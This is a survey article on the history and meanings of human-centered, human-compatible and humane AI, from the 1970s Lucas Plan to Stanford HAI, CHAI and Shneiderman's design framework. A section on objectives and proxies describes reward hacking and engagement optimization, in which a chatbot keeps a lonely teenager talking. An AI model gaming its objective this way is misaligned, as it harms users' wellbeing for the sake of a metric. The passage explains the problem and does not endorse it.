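# Human-Centered, Human-Compatible and Humane AI: The Emergence of a Research Field

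## What human-centered, human-compatible and humane AI refer to

Human-centered AI, human-compatible AI and humane AI are overlapping names for research on how artificial intelligence can serve the people who use it, and how it affects their lives when it does not. All three terms spread from the mid-2010s on. Human-centered AI means research and design that starts from people's needs, abilities and control over the system. Human-compatible AI is the programme of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, to build machines that pursue people's preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. Humane AI means AI that respects people's attention, relationships and abilities, and is also the name of a European research network.

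Even the single term human-centered AI is defined in different ways. The usual form in European law and policy is human-centric AI, meaning AI that must respect human dignity and fundamental rights, but Gaois, an Irish terminology service, treats human-centric, human-centred and human-centered AI as variants of one term. Its German definition requires economic benefit within European values and a person who can always intervene or stop the machine. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-Centered AI?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, defines the approach by the priority developers give to human needs, values and well-being, and does not require that a person be able to stop the machine. In *Defining Human-Centered AI*, Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou reviewed the literature and found that emphases varied enough for them to propose a new definition.

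### A seventeen-year-old and her chatbot

A hypothetical seventeen-year-old opens a chatbot most evenings to work on a history essay or a page of algebra. When she finishes, she stays and tells it about her day, because she is lonely and the chatbot always answers. Neither habit is rare, though using chatbots for schoolwork is much more common than using them for company.

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. Of these teenagers, 54 percent had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, 16 percent for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) gives a higher figure for personal uses. In its March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, 37 percent of those who used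 AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. The two figures don't really conflict, because Pew counted all teenagers while Common Sense Media counted only AI users, and discussing a feeling is a lower bar than getting support.

Loneliness is associated with heavier AI use. In the Common Sense Media survey, 54 percent of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Among AI users who often or sometimes felt lonely, 45 percent had discussed feelings or problems with AI, compared with 31 percent of other AI users. A single survey cannot establish which way the influence runs, and Common Sense Media allows that lonely children may go to AI for support or that heavy use may crowd out healthier ways of coping.

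### Objectives, language models and proxies

Her chatbot, like most current AI, is a product of machine learning. Developers choose a model and an objective rather than writing rules for the system to follow. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and the objective is the quantity that training is meant to maximise, or minimise if it is an error. A training program runs the model on some examples, computes the score, works out which small change to each parameter would improve it, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this, often millions of times. Training does not directly adjust the parameters for anything the objective leaves out.

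A large language model is a model of this kind, usually with billions of parameters, that is first trained to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the one that actually came next, the error is −log *p*, which is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. To lower its average error over an enormous body of text, the model has to learn a good deal of grammar, fact and style.

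The resulting language model is good at continuing text but poor at helping people, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. They show it examples of good answers. They also ask people to compare two answers to the same request, train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and adjust the language model until its answers score well on that prediction. Developers increasingly seek improvements through post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the International AI Safety Report.

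An objective has to be something a computer can calculate, and nobody can calculate whether a seventeen-year-old is better off for an evening with a chatbot. A developer who cares about that has to use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. The obvious candidates are her ratings of the answers and her engagement, meaning messages, minutes and return visits. These are reasonable choices. She would soon stop using a chatbot that kept getting her algebra wrong, so engagement and benefit tend to rise together as a chatbot improves from useless to decent.

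Problems arise when a company optimizes hard for the proxy. Suppose it tests two versions of the chatbot. With one, she finishes her essay in 20 minutes and logs off. With the other, she finishes in the same 20 minutes but talks for another 50. A company that keeps whichever version records more minutes will choose the second, whether those extra 50 minutes comforted her or kept her from sleeping. Ratings have a similar problem, since an answer can please her tonight and leave her badly prepared for Thursday's test. This is known as Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score in a way its designers did not want.

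### The neighbouring fields

Alignment means making an AI system act in line with people's intentions or values. People disagree about whose intentions and values count. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers often treat alignment as a formal property to verify with tests, while ethics researchers ask whose interests the system's objective represents.

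AI safety research is work on preventing AI systems from failing, being misused or escaping human control, including in catastrophic ways. Some definitions are narrower. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) sorts 69,290 conference papers by subject and uses "safety" only for work on highly capable systems and the dangers of misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. It puts the robustness of ordinary deployed models in a separate category.

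AI ethics is the broader study of moral questions about AI. In studies of publications, the term usually has a narrower meaning, because researchers need a rule for deciding what to count. Silva and Oduro counted work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable.

Fairness research makes up much of that smaller category. It deals with unjust differences in how AI systems treat people or groups, and with accountability for those differences. Silva and Oduro cite two well-known findings: error rates in face analysis depended on the combination of skin colour and gender, and a health algorithm in use referred too few Black patients for care.

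Human-computer interaction is the study and design of how people use computers. Its researchers watch people work with a system, build prototypes, and measure where users go wrong or give up. The field is older than the others described here, and most of human-centered AI's methods come from it.

### Three labels, three diagnoses

| Label | Home discipline | What it takes the problem to be | Typical remedy |
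|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centered AI | Human-computer interaction; law and policy for the "human-centric" form | Designers start from what the technology can do, and people lose understanding and control | Studies with users, designs that keep people in charge, independent oversight |
| Human-compatible AI | AI research, especially alignment | A machine pursues a fixed objective that its designers got wrong | Machines that treat people's preferences as unknown, learn about them and accept correction |
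| Humane AI | Technology criticism and product design; AI research in the European network | Products compete for attention and wear down relationships and abilities | Different measures of success, different business incentives, limits built into the product |

The three approaches propose changing different things. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2022) focuses on the design of the product and the organisation around it. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, rather than assuming that more automation must mean less control, and asks for designs that are high on both. Russell's programme changes the objective that guides the machine's decisions. Critics in the humane tradition focus on the company and what it earns from users' time.

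They would therefore ask different questions about the seventeen-year-old's chatbot. A human-centered designer would ask whether the student understands what it is doing, whether she can direct it and decide how much of the essay it writes, and whether she will be able to write a better one by herself in June. A lawyer who uses the term "human-centric" would ask whether the product respects the student's dignity and rights, including her rights as a minor.

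If a lonely woman talks to a chatbot every night, someone in Russell's programme would begin with her preferences and the chatbot's ignorance of them. They would ask how strongly the chatbot should take her nightly return as evidence of what she wants, and what it should do while it is unsure. A critic in the humane tradition would ask how these evenings affect her concentration and friendships, and whether the company earns more if she stays lonely.

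### Where the names overlap

Institutions do not fit neatly into the rows of the table. *Building a Shared Vision*, a newsletter article by Mandrekar and Heuer, lists organisations that advance human-centered AI. The list includes Stanford's institute, Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and the Center for Humane Technology, an American group that criticises the attention economy. It also includes the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against AI bias, and the Future of Life Institute, whose concerns include existential risk. The list is a fair sample of how people outside the specialist literature use the term "human-centered AI", though a newsletter is not an authority on terminology.

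Researchers who study publications class CHAI under AI safety instead. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety, and CHAI is among the organisations whose papers were gathered for the safety side. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a headcount of the safety field, lists it as a technical group with the equivalent of ten full-time staff. According to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, CHAI's mission is to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", which fits either classification.

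There are other borrowings. Stanford HAI names the Stanford Center for AI Safety among its partners. Roytburg and Miller use "human-compatible AI" for the goal that ethics and safety researchers share, without referring specifically to Russell's uncertain machines. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) described safety research as work on techniques for building AI "beneficial for humans". Most human-centered designers would accept that as a description of their own work, but they would probably not accept the definition that Silva and Oduro used six years later, so part of the overlap depends on the date of the definition.

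### What makes a research field

Using the same terms is weak evidence that researchers work in the same field. *Bibliometric Approximation of a Scientific Specialty* (Rons, 2017) describes a research specialty as a coherent set of problems and concepts that a network of researchers works on. Its members tend to attend the same conferences, publish in the same journals, and read and cite one another's work. For full disciplines, Rons adopts six criteria from the information scientists Sugimoto and Weingart: a distinct domain, a technical language, an organised community, a common body of theory and method, continuity over time, and institutions that train people and certify their competence.

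*Information Metrics (iMetrics)* (2012), a study of the research area that measures science and information, holds that more papers and new journals make a specialty only if its members have much stronger ties to one another than to outsiders. *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) proposes that a new area emerges as knowledge communities that were largely separate become integrated, which can be seen when the works that new papers cite stop falling into separate clusters.

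By these standards the three labels share at least one problem, the gap between a measurable objective and what is good for a person. Research under each label is funded and recruits people in different ways. *Philanthropies Back Human-Centered AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) reported that in October 2025 ten foundations committed $500 million over five years to AI that puts human interests first. CHAI's largest listed backer was Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its grants came to over $17.1 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum. The safety community around CHAI recruits through web forums, career advice and prize competitions, among other methods, according to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. Stanford's institute runs courses and fellowships within a university.

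Researchers in these areas also publish in different places. Fairness research began in workshops at larger AI conferences, according to *Strengthening Subcommunities* (2022), and later became a field with its own meetings and standards for judging papers. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted solely to AI safety, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, and much of the work appears as preprints and blog posts. Human-centered researchers often publish at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

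That last habit matters to anyone using publication counts to decide whether this is one field or several. Roytburg and Miller drew on twelve conferences and Silva and Oduro on ten, but neither set included CHI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers from two conferences, neither of them CHI. Silva and Oduro also assigned every paper to ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning, with no class for human-centered work. Their sample might not include a study of how easily the seventeen-year-old can steer her chatbot, and if it did, they would probably class the study as general machine learning.

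## From human-centered systems in the 1970s to the AI institutes of the 2010s

Engineers and trade unionists in Europe were calling machine tools and office computers "human-centred" decades before Stanford used the word for AI. They meant that a system let the people who worked with it keep their skills and gave them a say in how the work was done. This meaning is narrower than the one most people have in mind now, and harder to deliver.

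### The Lucas Plan and its relatives

In the mid-1970s Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft parts, was cutting jobs. In 1976 its shop stewards, the union representatives whom workers elect in each plant, responded with a plan listing about 150 products that the same workforce could make instead, including kidney machines and heat pumps. Management rejected it. Mike Cooley, a design engineer and union activist at the company, was one of the people behind the plan, and Gill (2016), in *Architect or Bee?*, calls him its architect. This description is a close colleague's tribute and probably gives him too much credit for a document that many workers wrote.

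The stewards argued about what a company should make as well as how. Cooley complained of an "appalling gap" between what technology could do for society and what it did. He also called it a myth that computers and robots would automatically free people from drudgery for more creative work.

Unions in Scandinavia had more bargaining power, because laws and national agreements gave them a say on new technology. The Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard helped the metalworkers' union study the computer systems that employers were bringing into its members' plants. Projects like this led to participatory design, in which the future users of a system help design it and try out mock-ups and rough prototypes before anyone builds the real thing. The West German government funded research and workplace trials under a programme to humanise working life.

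Gill describes the Lucas Plan as a catalyst for the Scandinavian and German movements. The dates don't fit this account very well, since Nygaard's work with the union began around 1970 and the German programme in 1974. More likely, people in several countries were reacting to the same machines and found one another later.

### Cooley's argument about deskilling

Cooley (1987) made the case for human-centred design in *Human Centred Systems*, published in the first volume of a new journal, *AI & Society*. Cooley argued that engineers habitually design out human judgement because they think a good design reduces uncertainty, and they see judgement as a source of it. Cooley thought this was a mistake even on engineering grounds, because people's ability to cope with the unexpected helps keep a system running.

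Cooley then turned to Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who invented scientific management. Taylor had managers time each job, take all the planning out of the workshop, and tell each worker exactly what to do. For some decades this made office work more interesting, because the planning was now done there. Cooley argued that office work was open to the same treatment. Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, had already written in the nineteenth century that the division of labour works on mental tasks as well as physical ones. Once a firm has bought expensive computers, it wants them in constant use, so it begins to divide up and time the work of the people who operate them.

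His main example from the shop floor was turning, the shaping of metal on a lathe. A skilled turner decides how to cut a part. With a numerically controlled lathe, a programmer describes the part as points, lines and surfaces and writes the cuts as symbolic commands, which the machine carries out. The program replaces the intelligence the turner would have used.

Among designers, Cooley pointed to architects who used HARNESS, a software package that stored a fixed set of building elements. The architects could only choose how to arrange them, which he compared to playing with Lego. Architects from a local authority had told a meeting of the British Computer Society that colleagues who spent two or three years on such systems struggled to find ordinary design jobs because employers assumed they had lost their skills.

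This is weak evidence by modern standards. The story about the architects is second-hand, and it concerns what employers believed rather than what the architects could still do. Cooley asked for research on whether the damage came from computer-aided design itself or from the way firms introduced it. His examples support the claim that some systems deskilled some people, but not that computers must do so. He wasn't trying to show that they must, since the rest of the article is about building them differently.

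Cooley described a method of programming lathes called analogic part programming. The machinist watches a display of the workpiece and the cutting tool and moves the tool with a crank or joystick while the computer records the motions. The machinist doesn't need a symbolic language, and the job still depends on knowing how to cut metal. For designers, he cited software by the control engineer Howard Rosenbrock that drew graphs of how stable a proposed control system would be and how fast it would respond. If the design was poor, an experienced engineer could get ideas from the graphs for improving it. Large companies and funding bodies showed little enthusiasm for the lathe method, which Cooley attributed to politics rather than technology.

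Both examples explain what Cooley and Gill meant by human-machine symbiosis. The phrase goes back to the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who wrote about "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960. It is usually taken to mean that people should supply the creativity and machines the speed and reliability. Cooley rejected that reading because a designer calculates something, looks at the result, changes her mind and calculates again, and nobody can say in advance when she will need to use her judgement. Giving the machine the routine parts and the person the creative parts would repeat Taylor's split between hand and brain within a single job. Cooley wanted a tool that leaves the whole job with one skilled person and makes that person better at it.

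The distinction still applies to chatbots. If the seventeen-year-old types in the title of her history essay and receives a finished text, she is in the turner's position after numerical control arrived. She is closer to Rosenbrock's engineer if the chatbot instead marks where her own draft does not support its conclusion.

The movement won some public money. In 1981 London's Labour administration invited Cooley to run the technology division of the Greater London Enterprise Board, where he set up networks linking universities with unions and community groups. The board then led a European project with nine partners in three countries to design a computerised factory system around skilled workers. One of its stated objectives was that the worker should dominate the machine. The European Economic Community supported the project with £3.8 million over three years.

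*AI & Society* came out of the same office. Gill, who was on a year's sabbatical there, wanted to call the journal *Knowledge and Society*. An executive at the publisher, Springer, suggested putting "AI" in the title and accepted Cooley's "human-centred systems" as the subtitle. This first pairing of "AI" with "human-centred" therefore owed something to the publisher's view of what would sell. Gill dates the launch to July 1986, though the first volume is dated 1987.

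### How the idea reached computing ethics

Most computer scientists encountered the term "human-centred" by another route. Bannon, in *'Human-centred' computing*, describes how Scandinavian participatory design influenced researchers in human-computer interaction. These researchers had taken up "user-centred design" in the 1980s and began to speak of "human-centred computing" in the early 2000s. They went into workplaces and recorded in detail how people worked, including informal practices that manuals left out. Bannon makes clear that this differed from the earlier criticism of Taylorist management, because the researchers were more interested in how workers shared out a task in practice than in who had the power to divide it up.

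In the 1990s, Batya Friedman, later a professor at the University of Washington, and her colleagues developed value-sensitive design, which extended the concern for values beyond the workplace. A team using the method works out which values a system affects and for whom, asks those people about them, and studies which technical features help or hinder what they care about. The team moves back and forth between these tasks as the design changes. It also has to consider indirect stakeholders, the people whom the system affects although they never use it. For the seventeen-year-old's chatbot, they would include the friend she no longer rings and the teacher who marks her essay.

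In 1996 Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published *Bias in Computer Systems*, which distinguished three kinds of bias: prejudice that a system takes over from society, bias that arises from technical choices, and bias that appears only once people use the system in a new setting. Fairness researchers later used statistics to study the same problems. Critics have often pointed out that Friedman's method helps a team find conflicts of values but does not settle who should prevail, a question the unions had answered by negotiating.

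### New institutes, 2014 to 2018

The second stage began in several places at once. In December 2014 Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt ran the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, alongside a large AI conference. A month later the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico to discuss the technology's long-term safety. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research grants.

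The Cambridge centre came directly from that second circle. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, announced that the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, would pay £10 million over ten years for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The philosopher Huw Price and the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani led it, with branches under Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Staff at Cambridge's existing centre for the study of existential risk had written the proposal. They left "risk" out of the new name, which fits the aims they gave. Long-term safety was at the core, but the aims also included autonomous weapons, responsible development and the different kinds of intelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh valued the length of the grant as much as its size,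 because it meant young researchers could expect to make careers in the area.

Russell's own centre at Berkeley opened in August 2016. Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years and justified it almost entirely on grounds of AI safety. It argued that a centre at a major university would draw people into safety research and help to establish the subject within computer science. Russell already had about $1.5 million from Leverhulme, $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from DARPA, the American military research agency. The name "human-compatible" left out the word "safety". It fitted the aim Russell gave at the launch, to make sure that AI systems benefit people, and his theory of how to do that came to define the term.

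The Partnership on AI followed in September. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, wrote that DeepMind had joined Google, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft to form a non-profit body for open discussion and agreement on best practices. In their press release, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the founding companies promised board seats to academics, non-profits and specialists in ethics. The partnership's full name emphasizes the benefit to people and society, and Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's representative on the board, said the discussion would also "improve customer trust" (Fortune, 2016).

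Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker, who ran a research group at Google, launched the AI Now Institute at New York University on 15 November 2017 (NYU Tandon, *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*). Gershgorn (2017), in *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger*, reported that they wanted to fill a gap, since there was "almost no" research on how AI affects society. That was an exaggeration, as the fairness workshops were three years old by then. The founders had first used the name for a 2016 symposium on AI's near-term effects, and it contrasted this focus with worries about distant superintelligence. LittleSis, a database of powerful people and organisations, reproduces an early self-description of the institute that lists labour and automation as one of four research areas, alongside rights, bias and the safety of critical infrastructure.

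Two conferences, which drew on different groups of people, opened in February 2018. The fairness workshops grew into a conference in New York, whose organisers later shortened its name to FAccT. AAAI and ACM, the main professional bodies for AI and computing, started the conference on AI, Ethics and Society (AIES) in New Orleans. AAAI also hosted symposia on AI and well-being around that time. Price, from the Leverhulme centre, and Francesca Rossi of IBM, a founder of the Partnership on AI, helped to chair the first AIES. *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, a 2019 essay in The Intercept by Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, traces part of the money for the fairness conference to a $27 million fund based at MIT and Harvard. Most of the fund's money came from the technology investors Pierre Omidyar and Reid Hoffman. Google, Facebook and Microsoft also sponsored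 the fairness conference.

### Stanford takes up the label

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li gave "human-centered AI" its American meaning in a *New York Times* opinion piece in March 2018, while she was working at Google. Google reprinted it on its blog as *How to make AI that's good for people*. Li explained the name by saying that there is nothing artificial about AI, because people make it, intend it to behave like people, and are affected by it. Her three goals were that AI should reflect more of the depth of human intelligence, that it should enhance people rather than replace them, and that concern for its effects, including lost jobs, should guide its development.

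Seven months later Li and John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former Stanford provost, set out nearly the same three goals in Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018). They named job insecurity, AI-generated falsehoods and bias among the reasons for founding the initiative. The idea began in a series of dinners among Stanford faculty and friends of the university, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI at Age 2* (2021). The institute formally opened in March 2019 with 200 participating faculty. Adams's *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* reports that the university's president thanked supporters for "foundational funding". It also describes close work with technology, finance, health and manufacturing companies to create "a community of advocates and partners at the highest level".

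Other universities used the same label, and the ethicist Mark Ryan later counted at least 27 university centres for human-centered AI. The Center for Humane Technology and the European HumanE AI network also began around this time, though they have separate histories.

### What survived from the 1970s

A few people connect the two stages. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist, was on the founding boards of *AI & Society* and chaired the 1987 meeting that introduced it to North America. He and Nissenbaum were later among the Stanford institute's first distinguished fellows. Li and Etchemendy, however, traced their institute to John McCarthy's AI laboratory of 1963 and did not mention Cooley or the unions. The later movement seems to have rediscovered the earlier one's ideas more than inherited them.

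Either Cooley or Li could have written "enhance, not replace." But Li also approved of automating the repetitive, error-prone or dangerous parts of jobs and leaving people the creative, intellectual and emotional parts. Cooley argued against that division in much of his article. Li's example of surgery is closer to his view, because the software monitors for slips and fatigue while the surgeon operates.

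Li's first goal is further from the older movement. Cooley wanted expert systems to leave workers their tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and cannot fully put into words, and he thought nobody should try to reduce it to rules. Bannon advised designers to leave the interpretation of information to people and not to count on advances in machine intelligence. Li and Etchemendy wanted to put more of the human intellect into the machine. Learning from data has since made that possible to a degree that neither Cooley nor Bannon expected. If anything, this makes Cooley's question about the worker's position more pressing.

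The biggest loss was control over work. The Lucas stewards wanted a say in what their company made. The Stanford institute opened with an advisory council of 17, chaired by Hoffman. Nearly all of its members came from investment or technology companies, and none came from a trade union. A later annual report (Stanford HAI, 2021) lists Mary Kay Henry, then president of the Service Employees International Union, as a council member. One advisory seat still gave workers far less say than the factory project in which their judgements counted as scientific knowledge.

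One gain was that fairness research and value-sensitive design had a place for people whom unions do not represent, such as the seventeen-year-old. Many people affected by AI encounter it as defendants, borrowers, patients or children rather than as workers, and the Lucas Plan had no place for them.

Some researchers have since returned to the question of skill. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025) argues that the term is empty as currently used, because all AI involves human thought, whether from users, designers or the hidden workers who label data and correct outputs. Guest proposes classifying the relationship between a person and a machine instead. It is enhancement when the user gains skill, replacement when the user's skill is unaffected, and displacement when the user loses skill and someone else's labour is hidden. The same device can fall into different classes.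 An adult who can already add loses almost no skill by using a calculator, but a child who uses one before learning to add may never learn.

Whether the chatbot enhances or displaces the seventeen-year-old's writing therefore depends on what she could do when she started using it. Guest's scheme requires a definition of AI so wide that an abacus can qualify, and the paper classifies by argument and example rather than by measuring anyone's skill. The scheme is still more useful than most definitions of human-centered AI for asking Cooley's question about a new product.

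### Did the label shield AI from criticism?

Ethics-washing means talking about ethics to look responsible and prevent binding rules. In the best-known version of the charge, published in The Intercept, Ochigame argued that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" as a lobbying strategy and had enlisted universities to make it respectable. Vicsek and Tóth (2023), in *Visions of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar charge against this field's own label, describing "human-centered AI" as a term that appeared in order to defend AI against criticism. The charge combines several claims, some better supported than others.

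The companies clearly had something to defend. In 2018 the press exposed Facebook's data breach, Google's contract with the Pentagon and Amazon's sale of face recognition to police. Over the same months, Microsoft, Google, Facebook and IBM published ethical principles or released tools for detecting bias. Ochigame distinguishes no regulation, mild regulation that calls for technical adjustments, and strict regulation that limits or bans a product, and says the industry could accept the first two but not the third. Microsoft's lobbying fits this account. The company supported a face-recognition law in Washington State that included tests for bias, while several cities were banning the technology's use.

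Companies also supplied money and people across the field, though to varying degrees. Industry created the Partnership on AI. AI Now took money from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind, and Li had been a vice president at Google. A charity's grant funded the Leverhulme centre. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from a co-founder of Facebook, but its stated concern was catastrophic risk, and it had no AI product to protect.

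The claim that the money changed what researchers concluded is difficult to prove. Ochigame's main evidence comes from California, where a bill to end cash bail would have expanded the use of algorithms that score the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In late 2018 staff of the Partnership on AI drafted a statement for the body that would oversee the scores. The draft treated bias mainly as a technical fault that better data and procedures could correct. Ochigame and three colleagues at the Media Lab had concluded from their own research that courts should not use such tools at all.

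Joichi Ito, the lab's director, complained privately about the Partnership that "they water down stuff we try to say". He and Mustafa Suleyman, its founding co-chair, also discussed how promoting AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing". The final statement did add that many experts believed nobody should be detained on a score alone without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this an easy concession, since none of the big member companies sold these tools. That also weakens the argument that this was corporate capture. The companies' interest would have to lie in the precedent for products they did sell, and Ochigame points to face recognition.

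Ochigame writes as an insider and a campaigner, had volunteered for a prison-abolition group, and quotes messages that others could not easily check. The quotations are still damaging, especially those from Ito, who had little to gain from them. But the essay also contains counter-examples. Ochigame's group opposed risk scores outright while working in a lab at the centre of this network, and Ochigame acknowledges that some of the research is useful and nuanced. Sponsors can bias a field by deciding which projects grow, without controlling what any one researcher finds, but a handful of cases is too few to show how large that effect was.

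Stanford HAI's *On Independence and Influence* (2019) addressed questions about the institute's funding two months before Ochigame's essay appeared. Etchemendy wrote that the institute sought money from five kinds of source to avoid depending on any of them: federal research funds, foundations, individual donors, corporate gifts and corporate research grants. He added that no outside body set its research agenda or decided whether results were published. This is a good answer to the suspicion that donors give orders, but it does not address the milder worry that an institute that needs donors will choose leaders and subjects they like. Etchemendy also held that companies should get a fair hearing alongside their critics, since companies would do the most to determine how AI affects people. Ochigame, by contrast, saw involving the companies as the problem.

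AI Now responded by changing its funding. It became independent of the university in mid-2022 and accepts no money from corporate donors, including the technology industry it wants to hold to account. The change suggests that its founders thought the appearance of dependence was harming them. It does not prove that the earlier money had corrupted the work, since they were critical of the industry before the change.

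The evidence is weakest on the label itself. Vicsek and Tóth give no source for their remark about why the term appeared, and the phrase "human-centred systems" was already thirty years old when Stanford opened its institute. Their study examines the content of 573 texts that five universities had published on their websites by October 2021, 352 of them from Stanford, rather than the origin of the term. Capitalism came up in only 16 of the 3,862 passages they coded, all 16 from Stanford. They also found that the institutes tended to write about humanity as if everyone had the same needs. Yet 48 percent of Stanford's texts touched on power and who makes decisions, compared with 6 percent of the University of Bologna's, and some of Stanford's interviewees called for laws to control the big technology companies or criticised the institute's own position.

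An institute that mainly wanted to protect its donors would probably not have published those interviews. It might have published a few to look open-minded, and the counts cannot rule that out. If the talk of ethical AI was meant to prevent regulation, it is unclear whether it worked. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville banned face recognition in 2019, when such talk was at its height. The charge is strongest against the Partnership on AI, where there are messages from participants, but it is a weak explanation of why anyone chose the term "human-centered".

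Critics of universities make a broader complaint that does not depend on anyone's motives. Yarden Katz told DigiLabour that academics now work like entrepreneurs, constantly forming partnerships with companies and the state, and that the way universities took up AI is a prime example. *Stanford, are you awake?*, a manifesto by Critical AI at Stanford, asks who benefits from AI and who bears its burdens. It insists that universities are making choices about AI and must answer for them, much the same demand that the Lucas stewards had made of their employer.

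### The institutes in 2025 and 2026

Stanford HAI is the most visible of the institutes today. In November 2026 it reported on a video system that monitors intensive-care patients for early signs of delirium, and on research by its senior fellow Daniel Ho into lawsuits that people write with AI. More than a third of the civil suits filed that year in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases, showed signs of having been written with AI. In September 2026 it published a discussion among its experts on whether AI can be slowed down, a subject once discussed mainly in the safety community.

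Russell's centre is harder to judge from outside. CHAI's website still works in 2026 and carries *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016), but the newest progress report in its menu covers the year to May 2023. A small research group can do good work without annual reports, and the 2025 headcount of the safety field still included CHAI.

The Leverhulme centre's founding grant was meant to cover ten years, which have now passed. Its new executive director, Rachel Adams, founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, which works on fair and inclusive uses of AI. Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, co-directed by the centre's academic director, Stephen Cave, announced her appointment. Adams spoke of the public interest and of research on AI's effects on society, but did not mention the existential risks from which the centre's proposal had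 grown.

Both conferences continue, and in 2025 FAccT met in Athens and AIES in Madrid. The AI Now Institute has become a policy organisation under Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, with staff for European policy, national security and local government. Its faculty adviser is the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. Bannon credited her studies of how people actually use machines at work, among others, with changing computing.

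## Human-centered AI as a design method and a legal principle

Designers and European lawyers mean different things by putting people at the centre of AI. For designers, human-centered AI is a method in which they find out what users need, build something users can steer, watch them use it and fix what goes wrong. In European law, human-centric AI is a standard that a product must meet however it was made, because people have rights that a company may not trade away for a better product. The design method requires contact with users, but even extensive contact doesn't guarantee that the product is legal.

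### Automation and control as separate axes

The best-known account of human-centered AI as a design method is Ben Shneiderman's framework, which came out of a long argument. In *Human-Centered AI*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he recalls debating Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab in 1997. Maes wanted software agents that would take the initiative because they knew their users' interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that users could understand and control.

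Engineers had long treated human control and automation as opposite ends of one scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale with ten levels in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action, and at level 10 the computer decides everything. The six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars follow the same logic, in which every step towards automation reduces the person's control. In 2020 Shneiderman rejected this trade-off and drew automation and human control as two separate axes, so that a device could be high on both.

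| Device | Automation | Human control | Reason for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag | High | Low | It has to inflate before the driver could react |
| Digital camera | High | High | It handles focus and exposure, while the photographer chooses the picture and can change the settings |
| Piano | Low | High | The player wants to master it |
| Morphine drip bag | Low | Low | It drips at a set rate |
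| Automatic morphine dispenser | High | Low | The machine controls the doses |
| Patient-guided pump with clinical monitoring | High | High | The patient asks for doses, the pump limits them and staff keep watch |

The pain-relief designs come from the slides of a talk by Shneiderman (2021), which also classed a patient-guided dispenser without monitoring as high in control and low in automation. With a patient-controlled pump, the patient presses a button when the pain gets bad and receives a small dose. The button then does nothing for several minutes, which makes an overdose less likely. A patient who is too drowsy to press it gets no more morphine, but this safeguard fails if a worried relative presses it instead. Even in this model case, then, the design includes limits on what the person can do.

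Shneiderman doesn't want every device to combine high human control with high automation. An airbag leaves no time for a human decision, so its makers have to earn trust by testing it carefully and monitoring it in use. The balance between control and automation can also change for a given task. Lifts now run with little human control because lift shafts are standardised and engineers understand them well. People who ride bicycles or bake bread usually want to do it themselves.

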